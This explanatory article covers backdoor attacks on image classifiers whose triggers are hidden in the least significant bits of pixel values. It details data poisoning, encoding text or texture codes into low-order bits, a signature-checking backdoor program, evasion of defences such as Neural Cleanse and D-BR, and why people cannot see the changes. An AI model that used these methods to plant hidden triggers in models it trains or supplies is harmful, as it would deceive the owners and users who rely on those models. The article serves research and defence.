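# Backdoor triggers hidden in the least significant bits of image pixels, and how randomising those bits removes them

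## Backdoors, pixels and bits

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into the classifier and that appears only when a picture contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. The classifier handles all other pictures as its owner expects. The trigger can be as plain as a sticker, or it can be hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which are the last binary digits of the numbers that record each colour. Changing one of those digits changes a colour value by one level out of 256, which is too little for people to notice, but a neural network can learn to respond to the pattern. A defender can erase such a trigger by replacing those digits with random ones, without knowing the pattern.

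### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. The picture enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A single neuron's output is called its activation. The last layer turns the previous layer's activations into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

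Training starts with a collection of labelled pictures. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters over many passes through the collection to reduce the total loss. This procedure doesn't distinguish true labels from false ones. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss can end up in the parameters, even if it is unrelated to the object in the picture.

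Data poisoning exploits this. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and labels them with the target class, which is the label the attacker wants the model to produce later. These images have little in common besides the trigger and the label, so learning to link the two is an easy way for the model to reduce its loss.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated what the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in the original images. They added triggered copies of randomly chosen images to the training set, with false labels, and retrained an ordinary small network without changing its design. They tried all 90 ways of turning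 one digit into another. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered test images, while its error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data.

Gu and colleagues' second experiment used photographs of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Testing such a model on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor, because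 those pictures do not contain the trigger.

### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly (some papers call it functionality). The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and a false label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), defines these measures in much the same way, but its poisoning rate also counts triggered images that keep their true label.

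Suppose a training set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. The attacker puts the trigger on 100 of the cat images and relabels them as dogs. The poisoning rate is then 1% of the whole set, but 10% of the cats. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also defines a rate for a single class, counted by label. Here 1,100 images are now labelled "dog" and 100 of them are poisoned, so that rate is 9.1%. The same attack can therefore be correctly reported as 1%, 9.1% or 10%, and a reader who sees "5%" in a paper that doesn't say which rate it uses could misjudge the number of poisoned images by a factor of ten.

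For example, on 2,000 test images (200 per class) without the trigger, the backdoored model classifies 1,840 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. A model without the backdoor classifies 1,850 correctly, so the backdoor lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. When the attacker adds the trigger to the 200 cat images, the backdoored model classifies 190 of them as dogs, an attack success rate of 95%.

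This example is a single-pair attack, which sends images of one source class to one target class. A universal attack sends images of any class to the target class, and to measure it a tester would put the trigger on the 1,800 test images that are not dogs. Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of the count. Including it would give a trigger that did nothing a score of about 10%, because the model would classify most of the dogs as dogs anyway.

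### Who can plant one

The most obvious attacker is whoever trains the model. Training a large network takes more computing power than most companies own, so many hire a cloud service. Gu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the customer sends off a network design and a training set, receives the trained parameters, and accepts them if they are accurate enough on a private set of test images. A backdoored model passes that check. The provider as a company need not be dishonest. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) attributes the threat to a rogue employee or a compromised server. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a firm that has a provider train face recognition for its doors. The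 system recognises the staff correctly, but it also lets in anyone who presents the trigger.

Downloading a finished model carries a similar risk. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign model on clean Swedish signs, as a user might when adapting it. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of Swedish signs with the trigger.

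An attacker who only supplies data has less power, because someone else runs the training. They can still post poisoned images on the internet and wait for a trainer to collect them. Wrong labels can give the attack away, since anyone who looks will notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Guo and colleagues observe that these attackers usually assume nobody is checking, or keep the poisoning rate very low. Some attackers leave the labels correct, which according to NIST typically takes more poisoned images.

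NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real-world incidents it lists involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, and none involves an image classifier.

### Why attackers wanted hidden triggers

A yellow square fools the model, but people can see it too. Li and colleagues considered this the main limitation of earlier attacks, because an administrator who notices strange patches on incoming images may audit the model or drop the provider. A trainer who looks through the data may also notice the patches. Guo and colleagues describe how, after the first demonstrations, researchers worked towards triggers that people cannot perceive and attacks that need fewer poisoned images.

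Defensive software gave attackers another reason to use faint triggers. Wang and colleagues review several defences that work well against triggers which strongly change a small region of the image. One of them, Februus, finds the part of the picture that most influences the model's decision, removes it and fills the gap with a plausible replacement. Its developers reported that this cut the attack success rate of badge, tattoo and colour-block triggers from 100% to nearly zero. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest patch of pixels that would make the model assign images of every other class to one class. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture has no compact region for such methods to find.

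Making a trigger harder to see can make the attack less effective, and this trade-off persists in recent work. *IU* (2026), a study of faint universal triggers, measures visibility by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which rises as the altered image gets closer to the original. At 28 decibels the trigger was barely visible and the attack success rate was high; at 32 and 34 decibels the trigger was harder to see and worked less often. The gain in concealment can still be large. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) compared a BadNets patch with its own hidden trigger on a human inspection test, where higher scores mean better concealment. The patch scored 8.3 and the hidden trigger 52.4.

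### Pixel values and bit planes

A digital colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format each number runs from 0 to 255 and takes up eight binary digits, or bits. Each bit is worth twice as much as the one to its right. The value 138 breaks down as follows:

| Bit, from the left | Worth | Digit in 138 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
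| 1st | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 2nd | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 4th | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 6th | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7th | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8th | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In binary, 138 is 10001010. Changing the last bit to 1 gives 10001011, which is 139, a shade that hardly anyone could tell from 138. Changing the first bit to 0 instead gives 00001010, which is 10, and turns a medium tone almost black.

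A bit plane is the set of all bits in the same position across an image. The plane of first bits looks like a crude two-tone version of the picture, while the plane of last bits looks like static in most photographs. The low-order bits are the last *k* bits of each value, with *k* usually between 1 and 4. Replacing them changes a value by at most 2^*k* − 1 levels, which is 1, 3, 7 or 15 for *k* from 1 to 4. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values and so 3,072 least significant bits.

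### Hiding messages in the last bit

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent so that nobody suspects it is there. Herodotus describes an early example, in which Demaratus wrote a warning on the bare wood of a writing tablet and covered it with wax. The most widely used method for digital images is least-significant-bit substitution. The sender turns the message into bits and writes them in order over the last bits of the pixel values. To hide 0, 1, 1 in the values 138, 138 and 141, the sender changes only the second value, to 139, because in binary 138 already ends in 0 and 141 in 1. The receiver reads the last bits in the same order and doesn't need the original picture. A random message leaves about half the values unchanged.

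Substituting the least significant bits hides a message from people better than from software. Li and colleagues explain that substitution disturbs the natural distribution of the bits, which neural networks are good at detecting. This is a drawback for sending secret messages but useful for planting a backdoor, because the network is the receiver. It learns the pattern from the poisoned examples, without being programmed to read bits. Li and colleagues based the first of their two attacks on this idea, using a string of text as the trigger.

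### What the attacker needs at the moment of use

NIST counts control over the data at test time among the requirements of a backdoor attack, since someone must still present the trigger to the finished model. For the yellow square, a sticker on a stop sign was enough. A trigger in the least significant bits requires control over the exact digital values that reach the model. An attacker cannot print the picture and hold it up to a camera, because lighting, sensor noise and the camera's own processing easily shift a value by more than one level. The attacker has to submit an image file directly, for instance through an upload form, or alter the data between the camera and the model.

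The file must also arrive intact. Resizing changes the pixel values, and so does lossy compression such as JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail. Li, Chen and Chen tested three other inconspicuous triggers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after compressing all the images, clean and poisoned, with JPEG 2000 before training. The attack success rate was only 12% for a trigger made of faint frequency changes, 48% for one that coarsens the colour levels, and 75% for one that slightly warps the picture, although all three do well on uncompressed images. None of them uses the least significant bits, but a trigger that does depends on differences of a single level, and there is little reason to expect it to survive compression better. Wang and colleagues propose doing the same kind of damage deliberately, by overwriting those bits with random values.

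## Writing a trigger into the low-order bits

Randomising bits erases a trigger only if the attacker wrote it into those bits. Li and colleagues suggest their first attack, which hides text, for an attacker who wants to use a particular trigger, such as a logo. The attack can hide a picture as well as text because computers store both as bits.

### From letters to pixel values

The attacker first converts the text with ASCII, the standard code that assigns a number to every letter, and writes each number as eight bits. "A" is 65, or 01000001 in binary. The word "Apple" becomes 40 bits:

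01000001 01110000 01110000 01101100 01100101

The attacker then writes these bits over the last bits of the colour values, as in any least-significant-bit substitution. Even values end in 0 and odd values in 1, so this amounts to making each value even or odd as the text requires. Writing the letter "A" over eight neighbouring values could look like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
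|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 120 | 121 | 119 | 118 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 124 |
| Bit of "A" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value after | 120 | 121 | 118 | 118 | 120 | 122 | 124 | 125 |

Three of the eight values change, each by one level.

If the text has more bits than the picture has colour values, the attacker returns to the first value and continues in the second-lowest bit, which is worth two levels. Writing a 1 there would change the second value in the table from 121 (01111001) to 123 (01111011). An even longer text continues in the third-lowest bit, and so on. Li and colleagues set the limit at four bits per value because they expect people to notice changes of more than 15 levels.

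### How much text a picture can hold

One bit plane of a 32 by 32 colour image holds 3,072 bits, or 384 characters, and four planes hold 1,536 characters.

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used the word "Apple" repeated 100 times as the trigger, which makes 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. In a 32 by 32 colour image, the first 3,072 bits fill the lowest bit plane, and the other 928 cover 30% of the second. No value changes by more than three levels. If the picture's own low-order bits are effectively random, about 1,770 of the 3,072 values change, made up of half of the 2,144 that receive one new bit and three quarters of the 928 that receive two. Every poisoned picture receives the same bits in the same places, and within each plane the pattern repeats every 40 values.

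MNIST's handwritten digits are smaller, at 28 by 28 pixels with one grey value each, or 784 values in total. The same 4,000 bits would fill five bit planes and put the last 80 bits in the sixth, where one bit is worth 32 levels. That would exceed the four-bit limit, which allows only 392 characters at this size, and cover the black background of each digit with visible speckle.

Li and colleagues also used the 500-character string on MNIST but do not say whether they resized the images. They probably did, since they report that the triggered digits were almost identical to the originals. In a 32 by 32 greyscale image, the string would just fit into four bit planes. If they also copied the grey values into three colour channels, it would fill one plane and part of a second, as in a colour image. It is therefore unclear how many low-order bits the trigger occupied in the MNIST experiments.

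### False labels and retraining

After writing the text into the images, the attacker poisons the training data in the usual way. The attacker adds the triggered and relabelled images, all from one source class, to the original training set and uses the mixture to retrain a model that already works. The same picture can therefore appear twice, once clean with its true label and once triggered with the false one, and the two copies differ only in their low-order bits. For MNIST, Li and colleagues retrained with a small batch size and a small learning rate, so the model saw few images between parameter updates and each update was small.

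They see an advantage in starting from a trained model. Cong Liao and colleagues had earlier added a faint pattern to the picture as a trigger, but it was too hard for a trained model to learn, so the attacker had to insert it before training began.

### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

The MNIST model was a small four-layer network with a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Because this is a single-pair attack, Li and colleagues retrained the model once for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits. Many of the backdoors had high success rates, but the weakest, which turned 2 into 6, worked on only 68.22% of triggered images. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.31 percentage points, to 96.19%. Gu and colleagues' bright pixel had worked almost every time on all 90 pairs, so hiding the trigger made the attack less reliable.

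Li and colleagues attribute the weak pairs to the distance between the two classes in the original model, because retraining has more difficulty creating a shortcut between classes that are farther apart. They expect a longer text to solve the problem, but they don't report testing one on the 2-to-6 pair. There may not have been much room for one, since a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels holds only 512 characters in the four low-order bits of its pixels.

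The size of the network may also have mattered. *Securing AI Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Ahmadi, Chen and Lin, 2024) used steganography to hide triggers in pictures of stop signs. Shallow networks had difficulty learning these triggers and were sensitive to their settings, while deeper networks reached an attack success rate of 98.03%.

For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network with a clean accuracy of 92.48% before the attack. This time the success rate was high for all 90 pairs. They also looked for the lowest poisoning rate that still worked well, and found that poisoning 4% of the source class gave an attack success rate of 96.6%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so that is 200 images, or 0.4% of the training set.

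The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains 39,209 training photographs in 43 classes. The attack had to poison 22% of the source class to reach 95.11%. This is about 200 images, the same number as in the 4% case, because GTSRB classes are much smaller, averaging 912 images. The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the class.

In a control on the traffic signs, Li and colleagues gave the selected images the same false labels but wrote no text into them.

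| Source and target class | Clean accuracy, with text | Attack success rate, with text | Clean accuracy, false labels only | Attack success rate, false labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop to speed limit | 96.78% | 92.59% | 97.32% | 0% |
| Warning to stop | 97.26% | 98.89% | 97.53% | 2.05% |
| Speed limit to warning | 96.83% | 96.41% | 97.02% | 0% |

False labels alone had almost no effect, so the backdoored models must have been responding to the altered bits. All the clean accuracies in the table are higher than the model's 95.31% before retraining, presumably because retraining also gave it more training on clean images. The control is therefore a better baseline than the original model, and compared with the control, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by between 0.19 and 0.54 percentage points.

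### Longer texts and other triggers

The length of the text strongly affects how quickly a network learns it. When Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the source class in CIFAR-10, training took 300 epochs (passes through the training set) to settle with 200 characters and 11 epochs with 600. The attack success rate also rose with length. In a CIFAR-10 image, 200 characters fill about half of the lowest bit plane, while 600 fill all of it and a little over half of the second.

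An attacker who runs the training can let it continue for 300 epochs, but one who only supplies data can't control when it stops and would have to use a longer text, which changes the image more.

Li and colleagues compared their text trigger with two BadNets triggers on MNIST, using a backdoor meant to make the model classify 4s as 7s. The poisoning rates are the share of training images of 4s that were poisoned.

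| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel | 50% | 80 | 99.11% | 99.49% |
| Pattern of four pixels | 10% | 5 | 99.22% | 99.19% |
| Text of 500 characters | 10% | 20 | 99.01% | 98.17% |

They stress that the text is easier to learn than the single pixel, and it did need only a fifth of the poisoning rate and a quarter of the epochs. The four-pixel pattern was easier still, needing the same poisoning rate as the text but a quarter of its epochs, and it did slightly better on both measures of performance. The text's advantage over the pattern is that it is better hidden. The comparison covers only one of the 90 pairs, and that pair is not one of the difficult ones.

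A single model can learn many hidden texts at once. In an experiment meant to defeat the Neural Cleanse detector, Li and colleagues planted 43 backdoors in one traffic-sign model, one for each class and each with its own trigger, at a poisoning rate of 5% per class. The attack success rate averaged 90.96%, and clean accuracy was 92.35%. They also trained a network of the same design with a single backdoor, using a 600-character text and 1,980 poisoned images, a rate of 100% of the source class. Its attack success rate was 97.12%, and its clean accuracy was 94.92%.

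### Texture codes at changing positions

In *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks*, Luo, Li and Peng (2025) replaced the text trigger used by Li and colleagues with the texture of a small picture and varied its position. They considered fixed positions a weakness because a detector can search for a pattern that always appears in the same place.

The attacker converts the trigger picture to grey and shrinks it to 16 by 16 pixels. The attacker then uses local binary pattern to compare each pixel with its eight neighbours, recording a 1 for every neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for every darker one, and keeps the upper four bits of the resulting 8-bit code. Luo and colleagues justify this choice by saying that the upper bits carry the main structure. That would be true of a brightness value, but each bit in a texture code records the comparison with one neighbour,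 so the upper four bits describe only four of the eight neighbours.

Next, the attacker chooses where to put the 16 by 16 block in the image being poisoned. A hash function computes a number from the image's contents, and a random number generator uses that number and a fixed starting number to pick the position. The position is always the same for a given image but generally differs between images.

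Finally, the attacker replaces the four low-order bits of every colour value in the block with the four-bit texture code, using the same code for red, green and blue. If the value is 138 (10001010) and the code is 0111, the result is 135 (10000111).

The block contains 256 pixels with three values each, and four bits in each value make 3,072 bits. This equals one whole bit plane of a CIFAR-10 image and is not far from the 4,000 bits of Li and colleagues' text. The text covers the whole picture one or two bits deep, while the block covers a quarter of it four bits deep.

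Luo and colleagues tested a universal attack by poisoning 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. They also tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, using a larger block of 28 by 28 pixels. They report attack success rates of 99.43% on CIFAR-10 and 98.51% on Tiny-ImageNet, with averages over five runs of 99.38% and 98.45%. Clean accuracy was 93.17% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.90% for a model without the backdoor, and 55.17% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 57.28%.

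These results are for ResNet-18. Changing the target class made practically no difference, but changing the network mattered somewhat more. The attack success rate was 93.50% on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV3-Large, a lightweight network, and 95.83% on Tiny-ImageNet with the more modern ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### Where the texture attack stops working

The attack depends on using at least three low-order bits, as Luo and colleagues found when they varied the number.

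| Low-order bits used | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.82% | 80.11% | 12.24% | 50.79% |
| 2 | 9.12% | 78.87% | 15.97% | 49.56% |
| 3 | 98.16% | 91.72% | 97.94% | 54.77% |
| 4 | 99.38% | 93.17% | 98.45% | 55.17% |

When the trigger used one or two bits, the attack failed and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 13 points. The network probably could not detect the trigger, so it could not distinguish the 5,000 false labels from true ones, and training on them made it worse at recognising the real classes.

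This seems to conflict with the success of Li and colleagues, whose text stays within the lowest two bits of a CIFAR-10 image. Their text may be easier to learn because it covers the whole picture, always sits in the same place, or only has to redirect one class. Luo and colleagues fixed the position in one experiment, but they used all four bits, and the attack already succeeded 99.38% of the time without a fixed position. Fixing it raised the success rate to 99.73%, and training settled after 18 epochs instead of 25.

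The attack also needs many poisoned images, which matters to an attacker who has to slip mislabelled images into someone else's dataset. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 5.44% with 1% of the whole training set poisoned and 7.12% with 2%, then jumped to 98.44% with 5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it jumped from 4.24% at 2% to 93.85% at 5%. The threshold on CIFAR-10 is therefore between 1,000 and 2,500 images, compared with the 200 that were enough for Li and colleagues' single-pair attack.

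The size of the block matters less. Shrinking it from 16 by 16 to 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate to 92.40%, and on Tiny-ImageNet every size from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 gave about 98%.

### Tests against D-BR and SPECTRE

Luo and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that their attack withstands two existing defences. The first defence, D-BR, looks for training images whose internal features change a lot when the image is transformed, then retrains the model in alternating steps to remove the backdoor. After D-BR, the attack success rate was still 85.94% on CIFAR-10 and 98.74% on Tiny-ImageNet.

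However, clean accuracy had collapsed to 11.75% and 0.70%, close to the 10% and 0.5% expected from random guessing. A model that puts nearly every picture in the target class would produce figures like these with or without a trigger, so the high success rate does not show that the backdoor survived. D-BR, at least with these settings, also ruined the models in several of the comparison runs. After ReFool, an attack that disguises its trigger as a reflection, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.98% and the attack success rate was zero.

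The same problem affects the ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Without any defence, all three versions of the attack did well on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate after D-BR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel bits, changing position | 98.43% | 6.96% |
| Texture codes, fixed position | 99.73% | 7.18% |
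| Texture codes, changing position | 99.38% | 85.94% |

The texture codes raise the attack's success rate by about one percentage point when there is no defence. The evidence for combining them with changing positions comes from the D-BR column, but the low figures there could come from broken models that happen to mostly predict a class other than the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, the plain pixel bits at changing positions had a success rate of 96.45% after D-BR, almost as high as the full method.

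SPECTRE, the second defence, searches the training set for images whose internal features are statistical outliers. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 298 of the 5,000 poisoned images, or 6%, and 7,202 of the 45,000 clean ones, or 16%. Picking 7,500 images at random would have caught about 750 poisoned ones. But SPECTRE also caught only 483 of 5,000 images poisoned with the visible patch of BadNets, so these results cannot show that a hidden trigger is hard to detect. For Tiny-ImageNet, Luo and colleagues list the same counts for their own attack and for a different, low-frequency attack, which looks like a copying error.

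Three other detectors, STRIP, SCAN and TeCo, did identify the backdoor. Luo and colleagues explain that although the block moves, its content is the same in every poisoned image, which leaves regularities in the model's outputs and internal features. STRIP, for example, disturbs an incoming image in different ways and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, as it tends to do when a trigger decides the result. Li and colleagues had argued, without running the test, that STRIP would fail against their faint triggers because the disturbance would break them. The texture block evidently survived the disturbance well enough for STRIP to work, although it changes pixel values by more than Li and colleagues' text trigger does.

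### A hidden signature read by a program

A network has to learn to recognise a hidden text from examples, but an attacker who controls the software around the network can skip that step. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) placed a small program alongside an ordinary classifier. The program reads the least significant bits at fixed positions in each picture and looks for a message with a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this string of bits, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

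The message contains the picture's true label and a text chosen by the attacker. If the signature is valid, the program swaps two of the classifier's scores so that a wrong class gets the highest score. Otherwise it leaves the scores unchanged. The network itself contains no backdoor, and its training needs no poisoned images.

Accuracy on pictures with a valid signature dropped from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10, and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that Ngo and colleagues scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Writing a new message requires the secret key, so an outsider could not do it by copying the hidden text from one picture.

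Capacity limits this method too. The signature used on CIFAR-10 has 512 bits, which fit into an image's 3,072 least significant bits. Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. The four lowest bits of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image hold only 12,288 bits in total, so Dilithium2 could be used only on the larger ImageNet pictures. Reading and checking the signature there took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture. If a single pixel is wrong, the signature is invalid and the program classifies the picture as it normally would.

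## Why people do not see the change

People miss the hidden bits mainly because the changes vary from pixel to pixel and the detail in a photograph masks them. The small size of each change is only part of the reason, since an average observer can see a one-level step in pixel value when it forms a large, regular pattern on a plain background.

### One level out of 256

Colour scientists designed the CIELAB scale so that colours an equal distance apart look about equally different. Its lightness values run from 0 for black to 100 for white. With the standard conversion for computer screens, grey 128 has a lightness of 53.6 and grey 129 a lightness of 54.0, so one level changes lightness by about 0.4. Later work put the smallest noticeable distance at about 2.3, up from the 1 that the designers intended, so by this measure one level is about a sixth of what people can notice.

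The smallest difference in brightness that people can see depends on what they are looking at. DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2024), a standard for medical screens, defines it using a pattern of soft light and dark stripes. The pattern is two degrees wide, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, and has four pairs of stripes per degree. A just-noticeable difference is the difference in brightness between the lightest and darkest points when an average observer can only just see the stripes. By the standard's formula, going from grey 128 to 129 on a screen with a peak brightness of 100 candelas per square metre is about 1.8 just-noticeable differences. People could therefore see stripes that differ by a single grey level, which is also why smooth computer-drawn gradients sometimes show faint bands.

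### Fine grain and texture

Low-order bits do not usually form broad stripes. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, describe the eye as most sensitive to patterns with 2 to 4 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle, and less sensitive to coarser and finer ones. They checked how well 34 image and video quality scores match human vision, using *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), which combines measurements from 18 studies into a model of how much contrast people need to see a faint pattern.

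Hammou and colleagues take 60 pixels per degree as typical for television. On such a screen, pixels that alternate between light and dark make 30 cycles per degree. Random noise contains patterns at every frequency up to that limit, but only about 1% of its energy lies between 2 and 4 cycles per degree.

Enlarging the picture makes the change easier to see. A CIFAR-10 image on such a screen is only half a degree wide, so anyone inspecting it would zoom in. At eight times the size, its finest pattern has 3.75 cycles per degree, where the eye is most sensitive. One-level speckle might then become visible in a flat area such as a clear sky.

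In most photographs, texture also helps hide the change. Hammou and colleagues call this effect masking. The stronger the pattern already in the picture, the more contrast a change needs before people notice it. Fur or gravel hides a change well, but the black background of an MNIST digit has no pattern to hide it.

### Distortion with each further bit

A random message that fills the lowest bit plane changes about half of the values by one level, so the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared changes, is 0.5. The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares this error with the largest possible value, 255:

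10 × log₁₀(255² / 0.5) ≈ 51 decibels

If the old and new bits are both random, replacing *k* bits gives a mean squared error of (4^*k* − 1)/6. The last column of the table shows how far the largest possible change moves grey 128 on the CIELAB lightness scale.

| Bits replaced | Largest change, in levels | Mean squared error | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Largest change in lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
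| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 51.1 dB | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 44.2 dB | 1.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.5 | 37.9 dB | 2.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 42.5 | 31.8 dB | 5.8 |
| 5 | 31 | 170.5 | 25.8 dB | 11.9 |

Each further plane lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by another 6 or 7 decibels. Li and colleagues give no measurement to support their limit of four bits. At three bits, the largest change in lightness already exceeds the threshold of 2.3. A four-bit change may still go unnoticed in a busy texture, but it is more likely to show in a flat area. The 500-character text stays well below the limit in a CIFAR-10 image, with a ratio of about 47 decibels.

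These averages do not depend on where the changes are. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) points out that the mean squared error is the same whether the altered pixels are scattered across the image or all in one spot, where people would easily see them. For example, the texture block used by Luo and colleagues replaces four bits in a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. This gives roughly the same error as replacing three bits everywhere, although the changes inside the block can be twice as large.

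### Similarity scores

Researchers who want something closer to human judgement often use the structural similarity index, SSIM. It divides two images into blocks, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of each pair of blocks, and multiplies the three results. The final score is the average over all blocks, and identical images score 1. The contrast term is

(2σₓσᵧ + C) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C)

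where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the two blocks. The constant C prevents division by zero and equals 58.5 for 8-bit images.

This constant makes SSIM insensitive to very small changes. In a perfectly flat block, random last bits raise the variance from 0 to 0.25, and the score drops only to 58.5/58.75, or 0.996, even though speckle is easiest to see in flat areas.

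Li and colleagues used a variant of SSIM called the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS), which lines up the two images to correct for a change of viewpoint and then computes SSIM. Writing bits into an image doesn't move anything in it, so PASS should be practically the same as SSIM for their text trigger.

Their second score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), uses a neural network trained to recognise objects. The software runs both images through the network and adds up the squared differences between their activations at several layers, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0.

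Li and colleagues compared their 500-character text with the two BadNets triggers:

| Trigger | PASS, MNIST | PASS, CIFAR-10 | PASS, GTSRB | LPIPS, MNIST | LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | LPIPS, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel | 0.9890 | 0.9916 | 0.9909 | 0.0068 | 0.0079 | 0.0063 |
| Pattern of four pixels | 0.9610 | 0.9714 | 0.9695 | 0.0247 | 0.0238 | 0.0214 |
| Text of 500 characters | 0.9994 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.000027 | 0.00014 | 0.00012 |

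The text scores best on every dataset, but it is compared with triggers that nobody tried to hide. A single bright pixel, which anyone can see against a dark background, has a PASS score of about 0.99, so a score that high does not prove that a trigger is invisible. Li and colleagues also found that PASS falls as the text gets longer, so longer texts, which networks learn more easily, are also less well hidden.

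Wang and colleagues used SSIM, LPIPS and difference images to assess how visible their own trigger is, which adds or subtracts a small fixed amount at each pixel. Some of their scores are hard to trust. Six of their ten MNIST digits have exactly the same SSIM (0.993159) and LPIPS (0.004201) as a photograph of a traffic sign, and the scores of the other four match those of rival triggers on the same sign. This looks like a copying error, especially since another comparison gives an SSIM of 0.864 for the same trigger strength on MNIST. On a CIFAR-10 example, SSIM rose from 0.9918 to 0.9937 even though the strength doubled from one level to two, so small differences between such scores mean little.

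Hammou and colleagues found that SSIM and LPIPS are poor at predicting which faint patterns people can see on a plain background. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the human threshold, SSIM reached 0.06 and LPIPS 0.29 or 0.39, depending on the network inside it. The best of the 34 scores reached 0.89. LPIPS did much better at predicting masking by random noise, where one version had the highest result of all, 0.90.

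SSIM's mismatch with human vision partly favours Li and colleagues. SSIM is most sensitive to very fine detail, which people see poorly, so it should overstate how visible pixel-by-pixel noise is. But it understates the visibility of broader patterns, and a repeated text may produce some because it isn't entirely random noise.

### Tests with viewers

Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report showing their images to viewers, and there appears to be no published viewer test of a bit-replacement trigger. The closest equivalent is in *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022), whose trigger reduces each colour value from 8 bits to 5. It rounds each value to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. This technique, called dithering, hides the bands that rounding can cause.

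Forty people learned how the attack works, then looked at 25 traffic-sign images mixed with triggered copies and said which of the 50 images carried the trigger. They were wrong 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were wrong 5.0% of the time with visible patches and 30.9% with a trigger that slightly warps the picture.

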